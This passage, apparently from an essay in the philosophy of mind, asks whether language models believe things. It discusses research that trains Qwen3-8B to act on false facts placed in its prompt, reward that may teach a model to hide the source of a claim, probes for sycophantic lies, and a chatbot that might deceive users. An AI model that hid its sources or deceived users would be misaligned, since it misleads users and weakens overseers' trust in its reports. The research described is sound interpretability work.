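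### Acting as if New York were in the Himalayas

Document training needs a separate run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on invented documents about up to 10,000 false facts, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each document, and then tested it on facts it had not been trained on.

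Here, "believes" means that the model behaves as if it believes. A reply counts towards the "belief rate" only if it acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. For the false fact that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, for example, a model might be asked to plan a trip to Canada's capital that allows for climate and altitude. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, or roughly 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. The model gave in to challenges more often than models that had received document training on a single fact.

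However, the models trained on one false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real or fictional, and compared the average probability of "real" for the two groups. The model trained to rely on its prompt kept most of its ability to tell the groups apart.

The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the belief rate on some tests, but they acknowledge that it also made the rate harder to trust, because the model might have learned only not to mention the prompt. They therefore looked for evidence not directly shaped by the reward.

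Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented in July 2026 in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. The lens estimates which words a network's activations at a middle layer are pushing it towards, including words it never prints. It multiplies the list of activations at that layer, h, by a fitted table of numbers, J, to estimate the effect of h on the final layer. The model's own last step then turns the result, Jh, into a score for every word. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" showed up. They included Chinese words as well as English ones because Qwen often uses Chinese terms.

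In the original model, a false fact in the prompt made these words much more prominent than no fact did. In the trained model, they were about as weak as for a true fact, both before and after the rewards. The comparison isn't entirely direct, because the original model wouldn't write replies that accepted the false fact. The researchers instead had it read replies written by the trained model. They found similar results when the models only read the prompt.

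This is evidence that the trained model was not treating the statement as false while pretending otherwise. It bears on the content question, but it too depends on interpretation. The method assumes that the model is rejecting the statement when "false" becomes prominent, but the same word might come up in a conversation about false teeth. And a model that doesn't treat a statement as false may just be going along with it rather than believing it. Sutradhar and Roger say that behaviour alone can't show which is happening for facts about the model's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it, and they make no claim about belief in those facts.

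### Logging thoughts

The philosophers who follow this research disagree about how much it can contribute. Chalmers makes the most ambitious proposal, a programme of describing AI systems by their attitudes. Its central challenge is what he calls thought logging, which means building a system that records an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. For the chatbot, the log might show that it judged that the bridge was closed, aimed to get the user to the market, and supposed for the sake of argument that the ferry was full.

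Newer tools that turn activations into sentences would not by themselves produce such a log, because a sentence gives only the proposition. An interpreter would still have to work out the attitude from how the state affects everything else.

Chalmers also proposes generalized propositional attitudes, which need not match everyday ones. A thermostat might count as representing that the room is at 60 degrees and aiming at 70, and a mouse's mental map might count even though it isn't much like a sentence. One advantage, he says, is that researchers can study a system's models and goals without first settling whether it has a mind.

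Davidson would say this changes the subject, since he thought nothing could have just one or two attitudes, as the thermostat does. Chalmers could reply that the new subject is worth studying, and for many purposes he would be right. An engineer checking whether a system has a dangerous aim may not care whether Davidson would call the aim a desire. But the constitutive ideal of rationality doesn't govern attitudes that a thermostat can have, so Davidson's argument from rationality doesn't apply to them, and finding them in a chatbot would leave the existence question open.

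### A game of Othello

Goldstein and Levinstein, who make a more limited claim for internal evidence, ask whether language models satisfy the leading theories of representation. These theories require, for example, that an internal state carry information about the world and affect behaviour. Their main example is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Probes on its activations identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model also played legal moves in games that began with an opening left out of its training. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers altered the model's representation of a square, its next moves changed to fit the altered board.

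This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model used the information. But the researchers still had to choose how to describe the board. Friedman and Duede point out that probes give very different results when researchers use the categories "my turn" and "your turn" instead of black and white. Later work described by Millière and Buckner also suggests that the model relied on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of a single consistent picture of the board.

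Goldstein and Levinstein also consider interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, and count Davidson among its defenders. On this view internal states are not directly relevant, and the greatest difficulty in attributing beliefs to language models is that their answers are unstable. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies that need more work. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs. Or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers might vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

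Internal evidence could help test the second reply. If a chatbot tells one user that a bridge is open and another that it is closed, while some internal marker stays the same and guides its other decisions, we would have reason to think it was deceiving one of them. Such a marker is hard to find, as shown by the probes that failed on sycophantic lies, but the success of probes trained on all the types of truth suggests that finding one may be possible.

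Friedman and Duede quote an earlier version of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper as saying that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for humans, but that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". The gap in behavioural evidence has since narrowed. In the published version, Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that break a programming job into parts, write and test code across many files, and try again when a plan fails. Such an agent gives an interpreter far more evidence than a chatbot that answers one question. They still consider the matter open, partly because a user sets the agent's goals and it usually starts each session with no memory of the last.

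### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers who search a neural network for states that match a checklist for belief are working at the wrong level. Their main objection relies on Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled when making a decision, whether or not one believes it. Suppose a driver has heard a rumour that the bridge is closed. If she is taking someone to hospital, she may accept the rumour and go the long way round, because finding the bridge closed would be disastrous. If she is going to a picnic, she may ignore it. Her evidence is the same in both cases, so her belief should be too, but what she accepts changes with the stakes.

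Their argument runs as follows.

1. Acceptances, like beliefs, guide what a system does, can concern many subjects, and have to be consistent to some degree.
2. So a state that meets the four conditions might be an acceptance.
3. Beliefs differ from acceptances in staying the same across contexts and in responding to evidence instead of practical stakes.
4. A probe trained on labelled sentences shows only whether activations predict the label.
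5. So such a probe can't show whether a state is a belief or an acceptance.

The conclusion seems right about the probes researchers have mostly used, and the experiments of Slocum and colleagues support it. Their truth probes gave similar readings for prompted and document-trained models, and they needed a range of challenges to tell the models apart. Accuracy is the weakest point in step 2, since people can accept things that are false. But a system that accepted only what it had good reason to accept would pass the accuracy test too.

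Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with behaviour and to vary its circumstances systematically, by changing the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use. They compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through the electric field they produce. Scientists had been applying signals to the whole fish. They realized only after watching fish catch prey that such signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

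The fish show that behaviour can tell scientists what to look for inside an animal. They don't show that what scientists find there matters less, and Friedman and Duede agree that work on mechanisms may produce important results. Researchers could also use a probe while varying the stakes. For example, they could give a chatbot the same evidence about the bridge in 200 pairs of conversations, with one conversation in each pair about a picnic and the other about an ambulance. If the chatbot recommends the detour only for the ambulance while the probe's readings stay the same, the readings behave more like a belief. If the readings change with the stakes, they behave more like an acceptance. The experiment would still depend on interpretation, because the researchers would have to understand the conversations well enough to know that only the stakes had changed. But the readings would add some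 evidence beyond the recommendations.

Internal readings are especially useful when training has distorted a model's behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for not citing its prompt, so its silence about the prompt became weak evidence. Its activations were better evidence because the model had not been rewarded for keeping the word "false" out of them.

### Would mental anomalism make any of these results idle?

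None of these findings depends on a strict psychophysical law, so they would be no stronger if such laws existed. A belief rate of 0.86 means that 14 replies in 100 fail the test, and an implanted fact may hold up under one kind of challenge but not another. Probes that were nearly perfect on plain sentences made errors on sentences containing "not". The interventions on the truth direction and on the Othello board show that changing one thing in a particular model usually changes another, which is the kind of hedged connection that Davidson accepted.

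These projects would still have a purpose if mental anomalism were true, but it would rule out some of what people might hope to build on them. Nobody could identify believing a sentence with having activations that lie in a certain direction, or make a thought log so reliable that its entries never needed checking against what the system said and did. Herrmann and Levinstein promise neither, since their conditions can be met to different degrees and they revise their expectations as methods improve. Chalmers's log could still be useful if its entries were fallible, as a doctor's notes are.

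Anomalism would make the most difference where a probe conflicts with the other evidence, as the signal conflicted with the behaviour of the driver who had paid the toll. Suppose a model writes the recipe for 450°F, programs the oven to that temperature and defends it against every objection, while a strict probe classifies the statement as false. If Davidson is right, the researchers should look for an explanation of the reading other than disbelief, such as the surprised tone of the invented documents.
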